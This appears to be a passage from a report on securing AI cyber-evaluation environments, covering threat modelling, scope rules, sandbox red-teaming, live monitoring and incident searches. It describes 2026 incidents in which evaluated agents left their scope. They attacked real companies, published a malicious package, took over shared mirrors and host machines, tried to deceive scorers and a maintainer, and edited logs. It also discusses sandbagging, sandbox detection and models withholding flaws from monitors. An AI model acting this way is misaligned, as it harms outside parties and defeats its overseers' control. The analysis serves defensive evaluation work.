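One objection is that nobody can estimate the probability of an unknown flaw. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in the mirror, and any probability an analyst had assigned to them in June would have been a guess.

*Forecasting the risk of software choices* (2024) uses attack trees to estimate how likely a software library is to have a vulnerability within a given time, based on the libraries it depends on. Its trees contain only OR nodes, because one vulnerable dependency can be enough to compromise the library. An evaluator could use these estimates to compare two package mirrors, but they probably understate the absolute risk from a leading model, because they rely on past records that mostly reflect how fast people found flaws.

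A cruder approach is to mark the flaw "possible" without estimating how likely it is. Branch C already does this in effect, since it has no leaf for the flaw. The evaluator can still compare controls without that estimate. Removing the mirror closes the branch entirely, and a stop control that misses one escape in ten cuts the branch's risk to a tenth of whatever it was.

An attack missing from the tree is a bigger problem than one with no number. Shostack points out that a tree for a safe may not include pouring liquid nitrogen on the metal and hitting it with a hammer, and that the method has no way to show when a tree is complete. He suggests checking it against STRIDE or published attacks. The tree here is certainly incomplete because it contains only failures that are already public. That is a good reason to favor controls near the top. A connection test protects against one mistake,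 while a control that stops out-of-scope runs might also stop attacks that aren't on the tree.

Attack trees also become outdated. Schneier expected their values to change as attacks became easier, but he was writing about attackers who improved more slowly than AI models do. AISI's judgement about internet access, for example, was in effect an outdated mark on branch B.

Shostack recommends pruning an attack tree by marking branches as impossible instead of deleting them, so that later readers know someone considered them. He also suggests testing whether they really are impossible. An evaluator can add the date and the model that each mark applies to. When a new model arrives, any mark made for an older one may no longer hold. The UK's Cabinet Office, whose guidance recommends attack-tree workshops, likewise says that threat modelling should become a continuous process.

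Regular revision is realistic only if the tree is small. Shostack says good trees are very hard to create, and describes a team working on threats to elections that tried and failed to sort its findings into a tree as a group, so individuals had to do it. A tree with three branches and five distinct controls is crude, but one person can revise it in an afternoon, which matters more when a new model may arrive every few weeks.

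Revising the values won't always be enough, because a more capable model can also find attack paths that the tree doesn't include. OpenAI warns that agents can combine weaknesses into paths that aren't apparent when someone assesses each weakness separately. An analyst working from last year's tree may give every leaf a sensible value and still miss such a combination. The evaluator therefore also needs evidence from people or models that have tried to escape the environment.

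## Adapting red-team practice to the evaluation environment

Companies have long paid security specialists to break into their systems and report how they did it. This is called penetration testing, or red-teaming when the testers imitate a determined adversary. A cyber evaluation is a kind of penetration test with a model as the tester, so the model needs the rules a human tester would get. The environment also needs its own penetration test, in which someone tries to break out before the real runs begin.

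### What the parties settle before a test

NIST (2008), the US standards agency, describes rules of engagement as the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a security test starts. Its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* includes a template for them. NIST says every test plan should settle the scope, who may conduct the test, the logistics, how to handle sensitive data and how to respond to incidents. Rules of engagement also authorise actions the organisation normally forbids, such as attacking its own systems.

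| What NIST asks for | Equivalent in an evaluation | What went wrong in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of authorised and excluded systems | Named targets, with everything else off limits | Anthropic's prompts set no limit on where to look for the flag |
| Prohibited activities | What the agent may never do, even to reach its target | AISI didn't forbid social engineering |
| Written consent from the owners of other networks involved | Agreement from any outside service or company the agent will act on | Nobody had asked the organisations that the agents attacked |
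| A separate account for each tester | A separate login for each run | OpenAI's runs shared one login for the package mirror |
| A call plan with current contacts | People at the developer, the evaluator and each shared service who will answer at any hour | One OpenAI team saw the message board in May, but the incident leaders didn't know about it in July |
| Criteria for halting, and for resuming | Events that end a run or a whole evaluation, and who decides | OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation continue after the alert of 27 June |
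| Removal of test data and files | Removal of the agent's notes, accounts and credentials | Agents used keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's mirror |
| Signatures from the test team's leader and senior management | Signatures from the laboratory and its partner | Anthropic and Irregular each misunderstood who had closed the network |

OpenAI did best on scope, since it limited agents to one intended vulnerability, and worst on halting. It is now writing escalation triggers graded by severity and specifying who may pause an activity and who approves restarting it. NIST recommends that testing stop after an incident until someone has dealt with it and approved resuming, but notes that organisations often suspend only the activities that involve the affected systems. That narrower pause helps little when the affected system is a package mirror, because every run uses it.

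NIST's list of excluded systems also needs changing. A human tester usually works inside one company's network, where it makes sense to list the few machines to avoid, such as the payroll database. An agent with internet access could reach almost anyone's systems, so the evaluator has to list the systems it may access instead. NIST asks for systems to be identified at least by network address, and preferably by name as well. At Irregular, the invented target shared its name with a real company's web address, and a list of network addresses would have distinguished the two.

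Consent matters even when the agent isn't attacking the service it uses. NIST warns that testing over someone else's network can look malicious to their staff and may violate the provider's policies. AISI reports that some of its agents' actions violated GitHub's terms of service, which GitHub confirmed.

One piece of NIST's advice is dangerous here. NIST suggests giving administrators the addresses of the testers' machines so that they can distinguish a test from a real attack, and says they may configure security monitors to ignore those machines where that suits the test. Ignoring the machines prevents false alarms about a trusted human team, but an evaluated model is one of the adversaries the monitors are there to catch. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders learned who was scanning the network, but they couldn't tell from that alone whether the scanning was within scope.

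A model also can't sign anything or pay for damage, whereas NIST expects outside testers to accept some of the liability. The rules therefore need two forms, a signed document for the people who launch the model and a prompt for the model itself. NIST recommends that human testers reread the plan during the test. A harness can similarly repeat the scope throughout a run, which seems worthwhile given how quickly Anthropic's reminders wore off.

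Human testers who are unsure about the scope can ask a contact at the organisation, but an agent usually has nobody to ask. An evaluator could give it a tool for asking whether a system is in scope, which would automatically reply "no" when nobody is available. Staff couldn't answer questions from thousands of runs, but the questions would still be useful, because an agent that asks about a third party's server has probably found a way to reach it.

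### Wording the scope

Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. It advises phrasing the boundaries as instructions instead of claims. This matters because a claim can be false, and a model that believes a false claim may misinterpret evidence against it.

To see how strong this effect can be, suppose a model is 99% sure that its environment is simulated, because the prompt said so. It then finds a convincing company website. It would expect to see such a site 95% of the time on the real internet and 20% of the time in a simulation, since security exercises often include realistic details. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the site is real is

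(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.20) ≈ 4.6%

A model that started at even odds would be about 83% confident that the website was real after seeing it. The model that trusted the prompt would need three independent clues of this strength to think the site was more likely real than not. These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a model can reason correctly from a false prompt and still attack a real company.

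Claude Mythos 5 reasoned less well than that. According to Anthropic, the model noted early in its run that publishing its package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution" if the internet was real. It then dismissed this worry because it didn't recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates and thought the date, 2026, proved that the environment was staged. The certificates and the date were both genuine. When automated scanners began installing the package, the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

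An instruction avoids this problem because evidence can't contradict it. An agent told not to access the internet must leave alone any connection it finds, whether or not it thinks the connection is simulated. Reviewers can apply the same rule without working out what the agent believed. The agent could infer from the instruction that there may be a connection to find, but this seems a minor drawback, since agents often test their connections anyway.

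Anthropic also thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the prompt had said it had internet access. An accurate description would probably help a model interpret what it sees. But the evaluator has to be right about the network, and at Irregular nobody was. Evaluators should therefore include an instruction with any description.

Other material in the task can undermine a well-worded scope. In the Mythos 5 run, a document inside the fictional company referred to PyPI, a real public service. Task authors could search their material for real names and services before the evaluation, and either remove them or say in the prompt how the agent should treat them. For AISI's ranges, a useful scope would have allowed agents to download tools but forbidden them to contact people, open accounts or publish anything.

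After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing the short, generic prompts used for research models with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt could reduce this tendency by more than 99%. The production prompt encourages models to stay within bounds.

This is a large effect for such an easy change, though the harness changed along with the prompt, so the effect can't all be attributed to the wording. Clearer wording also wouldn't have been enough by itself. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attacking agents, and in July a single agent found the 14 Hugging Face credentials that it then shared with the others. METR also found agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was out of scope, and clearer wording can do little to stop those.

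### Checking that tasks can be solved

Agents that can't finish a task by the intended route often look for another, so Anthropic and AISI both want evaluators to check tasks before using them. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle. AISI is adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and "solvable by the intended route". AISI's version is better, because a challenge can be solvable in principle even if the agent has to go out of scope to solve it.

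The most direct check is to write a reference solution and run it in the finished environment, with the agent's permissions and only the information in the prompt. The limit on information is easy to overlook. At AISI, the harder of the two cyber ranges sometimes ran with the other range's instructions, according to a reader's summary on Schneier's blog of AISI's technical report. A task author who ran the solution from memory would have succeeded without noticing the wrong prompt.

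Some tasks have no known solution, so the evaluator has to rely on the record of earlier attempts. ExploitGym included impossible tasks by accident because, as METR explains, it isn't always easy to tell whether a software flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's record of 198 unsolved tasks doesn't show which are impossible and which are merely very hard.

Removing all 198 unsolved tasks would damage the measurement, because solving one might show that a model is much stronger. It would also raise scores, since a model that solves 350 tasks gets 39% on the full set of 898 but 50% on the remaining 700. A reasonable compromise is to run the unsolved tasks as a separate batch, without shared services, with a smaller budget and with explicit permission to give up. The riskiest tasks would then no longer run under the loosest conditions, though evaluators would lose some information about what a model can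 do in a very long run.

A task can also become impossible after it starts. Two of the Claude models in Anthropic's incidents lost contact with their targets during a run. The harness could regularly check that the target still responds and end the run if it doesn't.

Broken tasks are common even at organisations that look for them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. It reinstated them only after they were fixed. If a tenth of the invented evaluation's 50 tasks were faulty, 50 of its 500 runs would start from a bad task. Automated checks aren't enough on their own. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed flagged environments as false positives, which kept flawed ones in training for longer.

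OpenAI says unstable infrastructure, subtle misconfigurations and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. In one of its training tasks, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular update time, but the interface had no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights and used them to set the time, and the training process rewarded it. Anyone who had tried the task through the interface would have found the fault in minutes.

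### Having the model test its own sandbox

Anthropic asks outside evaluators to let the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation begins. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape. It has instructions to stop and report if it escapes, and people supervise it closely. The sandbox has no internet access during this exercise and should ideally sit inside a second sandbox.

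Red teams find different faults by examining the configuration than by trying to escape. NIST similarly says that reviewing source code is usually the more efficient way to find flaws in ordinary software, but that it can't reveal defects in the interfaces between components or problems introduced during installation. Faults like these matter a great deal in an evaluation environment, where different teams supply the harness, the mirror and the network.

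Using the model under test to red-team the sandbox makes sense because the sandbox has to contain that model's abilities, which may exceed those of every earlier tester. However, the exercise cannot begin until the model is ready, which is when the developer is in a hurry for results.

Anthropic recommends testing at length, because an evaluation may involve hundreds or thousands of runs. Suppose that one ordinary run in 1,000 would find a certain flaw, and that a model with instructions to look for flaws is ten times as likely to find it. Twenty probing sessions would then find the flaw with probability

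1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

while an evaluation of 5,000 ordinary runs would find it with a probability of more than 99%. The evaluator would need about 300 sessions for a 95% chance of finding the flaw first. A short rehearsal therefore gives little assurance about a long evaluation.

The rehearsal cannot test whether the internet connection is closed, because the whole environment is disconnected. A model probing Irregular's sandbox this way might have found nothing wrong, and the open connection would have returned with the normal configuration. Evaluators still have to verify the live network separately, as Anthropic also asks. They should also delete the rehearsal environment afterwards, because notes or keys left in a shared service could help the next agent.

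OpenAI plans to make this kind of testing continuous. It is developing tools that use its own models to check the security properties of its research environments, such as whether a sandbox can reach the internet. The tests will cover supporting services and configuration as well as individual programs. OpenAI began with its existing red-team processes and is moving towards agents that test more autonomously. It recently discovered escapes from hardened virtual machines, which suggests the approach finds real problems.

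Continuous testing suits an environment that changes every week, but it covers only environments someone has connected to it. Anthropic had been using its models to probe its own sandboxes since it developed Claude Mythos Preview, but the July incidents happened on a partner's infrastructure.

### What if the model keeps quiet?

All this relies on the model under test to report flaws in its own containment. A model trying to escape could report minor flaws and withhold the most useful one to exploit later. *Evasive Intelligence* cites controlled experiments on the related problem of sandbagging, in which models underperformed on particular capability tests while performing normally elsewhere.

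The 2026 incidents give some reason to think most current models would report what they found. The agents mainly tried to get evaluators to mark their tasks as solved, and in this exercise the task is to find flaws. OpenAI also says its models' reasoning was highly explicit when they tried to deceive the automated scorer, so a supervisor who read the reasoning would have a fair chance of noticing a withheld finding. But almost none of the agents METR studied considered telling a human about the message board, and a future model may be less open in its reasoning.

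Evaluators can use the exercise without trusting the model, as long as they don't relax any other controls when the model reports no flaws. A reported flaw is useful whatever the model's motives, because someone can reproduce and fix it, but a report of no flaws is weak evidence.

If the evaluated model reports no flaws in the environment, other testers can check whether there are any. NIST says that outside assessors may offer an independent view that internal ones can't, though it warns that giving outsiders access creates its own risks and advises organisations to vet them. It also advises against a team made up only of specialists in one area, because much of their work would overlap. Ten copies of the evaluated model would have the same problem, so a better team might include human specialists and another developer's model.

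A second tester also allows a rough estimate of how much both have missed. Suppose that the evaluated model finds 12 flaws and human testers find 10, and that 6 of these are the same. If the two searches are independent and all flaws are equally easy to find, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 16, so about four remain. In practice, some flaws are much harder to find than others, which makes the estimate too low. If the model deliberately reported only obvious flaws, the overlap would be larger and the estimate lower still, so a low estimate may not mean that few flaws remain.

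An evaluator could also plant a few known flaws and see whether the model reports them. If it doesn't, it is either less capable or less honest than expected, which is useful to know before the evaluation. Passing is less informative than failing, because a model that suspected a test could report the planted flaws and hide the others.

### Assuming the agent is already hostile

Security teams can avoid the question of honesty by starting from an assumed breach. They suppose an attacker already controls some part of the system and test whether the next boundary holds. OpenAI's new design for its research environments likewise assumes that any workload, service or machine may be compromised.

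*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) shows why it can help to leave the model out of a red-team test. It describes a design for AI agents in which a separate validator checks each action the model proposes before another program carries it out. Fokou first tested the design by giving harmful requests to three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B). The models refused to propose the harmful actions, so no attack succeeded with the full validator, with safety instructions alone or with no protection at all. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether either defence worked. A smaller model, Qwen 2.5 3B, did comply with harmful requests in a brief manual test.

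In what Fokou calls "Assume-Compromise Evaluation", a program sends harmful actions directly to the validator, as if the model had already decided to take them. The differences between the configurations then became visible:

| Configuration | Harmful actions blocked, of 280 | Legitimate actions blocked, of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| No validator | 0 | Not applicable |
| Validator, default settings | 277 (98.9%) | 0 |
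| Validator, maximum security | 280 (100%) | 18 (36%) |

These results are better evidence for the method than for the product. Fokou designed both the validator and the test, and improved the validator's rules after early testing exposed gaps. The sample of fifty legitimate actions is also small. A validator that raises false alarms on nearly 6% of legitimate actions would still raise none in a sample that size about one time in 20.

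Even the default setting's small miss rate could matter against a persistent agent. If each harmful attempt had an independent 3 in 280 chance of getting through, an agent that made 100 attempts would have about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once. If the maximum setting blocked 36% of an agent's legitimate commands, however, an evaluator could no longer tell whether a low score came from the model or from the validator.

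The lesson about refusals applies to any environment with a clean record. AISI reports that none of its agents tried to break out of their virtual machines. That is reassuring about the agents, but the incident didn't test whether the virtual machines could contain them. Such runs are not evidence that the boundary would hold against a less restrained model.

For the evaluation environment, an assumed-breach test could start from several positions:

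| Suppose the agent controls | Boundary to test | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Its sandbox | The block on direct internet access | It held |
| The machine hosting the sandbox | The network controls outside that machine | They held on 9 July |
| The package mirror | Limits on what the mirror can reach | They failed |
| Any credential stored within reach | Limits on what that credential opens | They failed on 19 July, when agents reached cloud secrets |

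A script can make harmless connection attempts from each position and confirm that the environment refuses them. The script needs no model and runs quickly, so an evaluator could run it before every evaluation. Testing from the mirror would have been especially useful at OpenAI, because the agents reached that position. An organisation might resist this test because it means treating a service that everyone trusts as compromised.

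The script covers only what its author thought of. The model's own search for flaws is more inventive and less predictable, so the two methods complement each other. Under assumed breach, scope statements and system prompts provide no protection, because they work only if the model cooperates.

### Lessons from malware analysis

Malware analysts have dealt for decades with programs that act harmlessly when they detect a sandbox. They call a program's check for a sandbox a "red pill", and an attempt to hide the sandbox a "blue pill", after the film *The Matrix*.

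*Evasive Intelligence* argues that an AI agent could plausibly do the same when it works over many steps, can inspect its surroundings and has something to gain by appearing safe. An agentic evaluation meets the first two conditions by design. The paper cites studies in which researchers could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal state of openly available models, and this ability grew with model size. The paper doesn't claim that agents are malware, and its argument is an analogy rather than an experiment, but the analogy leads to several practical recommendations.

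The evaluator should first list what the agent can observe that distinguishes the test from real use, and what the agent might gain by acting on those observations. This list belongs in the threat model with the agent's other knowledge.

Evaluators should run the same tasks under several versions of the harness, with different tools, logging or response times, and report the worst case. For a test of dangerous capabilities, the worst case is the highest score, because the model may be hiding what it can do. If a model solves 40% of tasks in one version and 55% in another, its developer should plan safeguards for 55%.

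Testing four versions of the invented evaluation would take 2,000 runs instead of 500, and the extra runs would give agents more opportunities to leave their scope. Reporting the highest of several scores also biases the result upward. If the model's true rate is 40% in all four versions and the runs are independent, chance alone would make the highest score about two percentage points too high on average. This bias is tolerable when setting safeguards, where a little excess caution does no great harm, but less so when comparing two models.

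*Evasive Intelligence* recommends realistic interfaces and dummy services as part of what it calls shadow executions. Evaluators compare the agent's behaviour in these executions with its behaviour in the standard test. A dummy package registry would have let Mythos 5 "publish" its package without harming anyone, and the evaluator would have learned just as much about the model. It is hard to predict which services an agent will try to use, and building convincing copies of them takes work.

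Another recommendation is to treat an agent's probing of its environment as a risk signal, and to limit its effect with narrow permissions, rate limits and checks on high-impact actions. This signal is noisy in a cyber evaluation because probing the target is part of the task, and AISI notes that agents often explore an environment to learn what they can access. The signal becomes useful when evaluators separate probes of the target from probes of the harness, the host or the shared services. They also have to exclude rehearsals in which they asked the model to probe.

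The last recommendation is to repeat adversarial audits at unpredictable times after deployment, so that evaluators don't rely on a model's good behaviour during one scheduled test. Unannounced tests are also useful for checking the environment. NIST observes that administrators sometimes tighten their settings before a scheduled assessment and restore them afterwards. An evaluator who tests the network only on the morning of an important evaluation could miss a connection that a colleague opens for a routine evaluation the following week.

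## Monitoring runs, stopping them and investigating afterwards

An environment that has passed its tests can still fail during a run, so evaluators also have to know what agents are doing as the run proceeds. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. An evaluation produces several kinds of evidence, and each is incomplete.

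### What each source of evidence can show

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data moved | The purpose, and usually the content of encrypted traffic |
| Host sensors | Programs starting, accounts gaining privileges and files changing on a machine | Anything on a machine without a sensor, such as a stranger's server |
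| Tool calls | The commands the agent issued and the replies it got | What a command set off elsewhere after the reply came back |
| The model's reasoning | What the agent was trying to do, sometimes before it did it | Anything the model didn't write down |
| The whole transcript | How the agent got from the assigned task to the harmful act | Events that never appeared in a prompt, a command or a reply |

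In AISI's incident, a network record of data leaving through Tor alerted the team, but it couldn't show that an agent was trying to deceive the maintainer of an open-source project. The team learned that by reading the agent's activity. Network records are quick to check for every run, while transcripts take much longer. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* describes thousands of transcripts from its testing, each containing the equivalent of dozens of pages of text.

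OpenAI's alert of 19 July came from the log of requests to its identity systems. The company is now collecting the same basic set of identity, network and administrative records across all its research environments. It is also installing more host sensors to detect workloads that behave oddly or gain privileges. Such sensors might have raised an alarm on 9 July, when two agents took over the machines hosting their sandboxes.

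Investigators can combine these records only if they can match each one to a run. If the network log identifies a machine, the mirror's log identifies a shared login and the transcript identifies a task, someone has to work out by hand which entries belong together. Including a run number in every record avoids most of this work, and takes little effort if the evaluator sets it up before the first run.

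### Keeping records where the agent can't reach them

An agent that controls its sandbox can change anything stored there, including a log of its own commands. The official log is safest if it is written outside the sandbox as each message passes, because edits like those that agents at OpenAI attempted then affect only the agent's own copy.

Host sensors need more care because they run on the machine they watch. Once an agent has taken over that machine, the evaluator can trust only what the sensor had already sent elsewhere. The sensor should therefore send each record immediately to a store that accepts new entries but doesn't let the sender change old ones. If a sensor suddenly stops sending records, that should trigger an alarm.

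Staff can destroy evidence too, usually while repairing the damage. Before OpenAI rebuilt its compromised mirror in July, it preserved the old one's storage. This is good practice because the rebuilt machine holds no trace of the compromise. Evaluators also have to keep records long enough to investigate incidents they discover late. Anthropic found its January incident in August, so deleting transcripts after six months could have destroyed the evidence. But the stored material includes old credentials and attack code, so access to it must be strictly limited.

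### Detection in the published cases

The time between a harmful act and the end of the run is the time a signal takes to reach somebody plus the time that person takes to act on it.

| | AISI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity began | 25 July | 26 June, when agents took over the mirror | January |
| Signal reached staff | 28 July | 27 June | None during the runs |
| Response | All runs ended within an hour | Evaluation continued, with a short pause, until 19–20 July | Search of old transcripts, from 23 July |

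AISI was slow to detect the problem but acted quickly once it did. The team running the evaluation soon found that the agent had proposed a malicious change to a real project, which made an innocent explanation unlikely. AISI ended the runs and disabled internal access to the most capable models.

At OpenAI, by contrast, the alert arrived within about a day of the takeover, but the responders let the evaluation continue. A faster alert would not have changed that decision.

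Anthropic had no signal at all until it went looking. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations, a few of them in real time, but Anthropic says it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. If a laboratory had reviewed a random tenth of the transcripts in Anthropic's first search, the chance of including at least one of the six bad runs would have been

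1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 47%

and the reviewer would still have had to recognise it.

Outsiders can also spot a problem during a run. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison reproduces, shows that while the agent was still active, someone publicly warned that the proposed code contained malware. The agent denied it. This person presumably didn't know that a government institute was running the account, and so couldn't have called AISI. An evaluator that lets agents onto the live internet could at least make its traffic traceable to a staffed contact address, though some sites would then block it.

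### Watching runs live

All three organisations have since added monitoring of runs in progress. Anthropic's blocking classifier looks for a model that aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. AISI had real-time monitoring in place before it resumed most of its evaluations in October. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had focused them more on internal coding agents than on research workloads. It now aims to monitor every workload in which a model has tools.

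Anthropic also requires outside organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor the runs continuously. The monitor, which can be another model or a set of rules, must cover the model's thinking, actions and network activity, and must be given the scope of the exercise. If a run goes outside that scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the exercise.

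The scope matters because an evaluator needs to detect hacking of the wrong target, not all hacking. Anthropic tested the cyber classifiers that it ships with released models on transcripts from three of its incidents. They flagged every transcript within the first 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), probably because the instructions described an offensive security exercise. They also flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript, many of them before the model had reached the internet. Blocking the model whenever these classifiers flagged it would have prevented the incidents, but only by stopping the evaluation as well.

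A different classifier, from the "auto mode" of Anthropic's coding product, checks whether each proposed action is dangerous or conflicts with what the user probably wants. It would have blocked 66% of the actions by Claude Mythos 5 and 55% of those by Claude Opus 4.7, but only 7% of those by the unreleased research model. Anthropic suggests that the research model's attack looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, which the classifier's instructions told it not to block. A monitor may therefore be less useful if it is told that an exercise is under way but not which machines belong to it.

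The same test gives a good reason to end a run instead of only blocking an action. When Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from the points where auto mode would have blocked it, the model often tried a similar action and was blocked again. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company and went back to gathering information. Anthropic did only a few of these replays and thinks the blocks would mostly have worked. But each new attempt gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake, and ending the run prevents further attempts. The drawback is that one false alarm can throw away thirty hours of legitimate work.

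Anthropic had to modify the classifier for training runs. If a model loses reward whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, training may teach it to evade the monitor instead of to stop misbehaving. An evaluation that doesn't update the model avoids this problem.

### Why monitors need independent signals

A monitor can accept a model's mistaken account of its situation. This is the main reason to give the monitor evidence that the model didn't write, such as network logs.

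The model's reasoning may also become less useful for monitoring over time. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than AISI expected. Monitoring that works today because models explain themselves clearly may not work on the next model.

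Network evidence also has gaps. A list of permitted sites can't distinguish an agent downloading a tool from GitHub from one trying to deceive a maintainer there, as AISI's agent did, so a monitor has to read what the agent is doing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one leading model reviews another's actions and reasoning alongside conventional security and network monitoring.

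An evaluator who uses two monitors has to decide what to do when they disagree. Suppose each monitor catches 80% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Bad runs caught | Good runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Act if either monitor raises a flag | 96% | About 2% |
| Act only if both do | 64% | 0.01% |

If a test could hurt strangers, it makes sense to pause the run when either monitor flags it. Whether both monitors flag it can then determine how urgently to wake somebody up. An evaluator running harmless spreadsheet tasks in a sealed environment might reasonably pause only when both monitors flag the run.

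### Who stops a run, and how quickly

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag something concerning. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page someone at any hour, and that person can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that terminates an evaluation if nobody answers the page soon enough.

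The pause rule is the most valuable part because it makes responders justify letting an evaluation continue. Under the rule, the staff who let the evaluation continue on 27 June would have needed a good reason, and knowing which evaluation was scanning the network wouldn't have been enough. One remaining gap is that OpenAI describes the rule for alerts from monitors that read the model's reasoning, while the June alert came from a conventional security tool. The company is still developing the severity levels that will also cover security signals.

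If both steps take the full half hour, a run could continue for an hour after the monitor flags a problem. That is a fast response for a security team, but an agent can do damage in that time. Fifteen systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package in about an hour. Live blocking therefore has to stop the first harmful act, while the pause rule limits what follows.

Even a clear decision to stop can take days to carry out. OpenAI stopped its active ExploitGym runs shortly after investigating the alert of 19 July, and on 20 July it began blocking the evaluation from running. By 23 July it had reports that every workload using the research model's family had been shut down. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family that it had only then identified.

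OpenAI is building tools to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, type of agent or evaluation task. These would let it stop everything affected by a fault, such as all evaluations of a dangerous model or all runs of a broken task. An evaluator with a few hundred runs could get most of the benefit from an up-to-date list of active runs and a command to stop them, provided someone has tested the command before an emergency.

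OpenAI's new response plan will also specify who may pause or stop an activity, isolate systems, order other containment measures, coordinate notices to affected parties and approve a restart. OpenAI hasn't published their names or ranks. It would be sensible to let any on-call responder stop a run without asking permission, and to require someone senior to approve restarting it. An unnecessary stop usually wastes computing time and delays a result, which is less harmful than a mistaken restart that puts agents back on a third party's servers, as happened after OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

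### Would OpenAI's new monitoring have worked?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. It dates the first disclosure of secrets from Hugging Face's servers to the early hours of 11 July, so the page would have arrived by about the early hours of 10 July. That would have given the responders much more time than the new rules allow them.

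The estimate is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. In a related experiment, OpenAI found that its automatic reviewer for coding agents would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested. But OpenAI made both estimates after studying the incident, and says hindsight helped it improve its detection of this kind of behaviour, so its monitors should do well on this particular attack.

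The estimate also leaves out how staff would respond to an alert. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the breach and understood much of what it meant. An extra alert in July would have helped only if the people receiving it had acted differently, so the claim depends on the pause rule as much as on the monitor.

### False alarms and people who dismiss warnings

Staff may understandably dismiss warnings, because most warnings about rare events are false. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs, of which six were bad. On those runs, a monitor that caught 95% of bad runs and wrongly flagged only one good run in 1,000 would produce about 141 false alarms and fewer than six real ones. About 96% of its alarms would be false, so staff who dismissed them all would usually be right but would miss every bad run.

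By spring 2026, automated checks of Anthropic's training environments were also flagging problems faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags, so Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissal and wants to work more closely with environment owners to make the flags more precise. Both changes are necessary because stricter criteria alone would lengthen the queue and give reviewers another reason to hurry.

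The pause rule could make matters worse, because every false alarm that nobody resolves in time delays a run. Researchers who lose a weekend's run to a faulty monitor will ask for a less sensitive one, and they may get it. The alarm threshold should therefore be set by someone who isn't waiting for the run's results.

An evaluator can also add signals that rarely give false alarms. OpenAI is adding what it calls "deception-based tripwires", which usually means decoys such as a fake credential or an unused server that no legitimate task needs. If the tripwire lies outside the scope, an agent that touches it has left the scope, and a reviewer doesn't have to interpret its actions to establish that. OpenAI is also adding automated checks that regularly test whether its controls work. These could include a harmless staged violation, to see whether the alarm reaches a person and what that person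 does.

Writing down the reason for dismissing an alert takes a minute and gives a later investigator something to examine. A different reviewer could then reread a random sample of the dismissals every week. If five in 100 of the dismissed alerts turn out to be real, the evaluator learns that its reviewers are missing real incidents, which the monitor's own statistics would not show.

### Searching old transcripts

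After an incident, evaluators need to know whether it has happened before. AISI had few enough runs (122) to review them all, using automated scanning and experts who read transcripts. It is now auditing past evaluations too.

Anthropic had far too many for that. Its first search, done quickly so that it could disclose soon, covered only cyber evaluations in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The January incident was outside that set, so reading the chosen transcripts more carefully would not have found it. The original incidents had happened because people were wrong about which environments had internet access, so a search limited by the same kind of belief risked missing others. A complete list of runs, taken from the systems that launched them, is a better starting point.

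The second search had two stages. A scan for simple signs, such as public network addresses and web addresses, first cut about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million (1.9%), and Claude then reviewed only those.

The search has two stages to save money. If having a model review a transcript cost ten cents (an invented figure), reviewing every transcript would cost $48 million, while reviewing only the flagged ones would cost $920,000. However, the reviewer never sees the transcripts that the scan misses. If the scan flags 99% of the relevant transcripts and the reviewer recognises 90% of those, the whole search finds 89%. The scan should therefore flag transcripts generously, even though most of them will be harmless. In Anthropic's case, seven of the 9.2 million flagged runs were incidents, or about one in 1.3 million.

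The search found the four known incidents again, which was a useful test but not a demanding one, because the people who designed the search already knew what those incidents looked like. The search also covered only transcripts. Comparing them with network logs could reveal outside connections that don't appear in any transcript.

Smaller evaluators can follow published methods. AISI recommends putting transcripts into a structured database and reading at least a few by hand before automating anything, choosing them by length or by whether the agent passed. Long failed runs and surprisingly quick successes seem good places to start looking for agents that left their scope. NIST describes a paper that covers the steps from preparing the logs to designing and validating a scanner, with repeated rounds of improvement.

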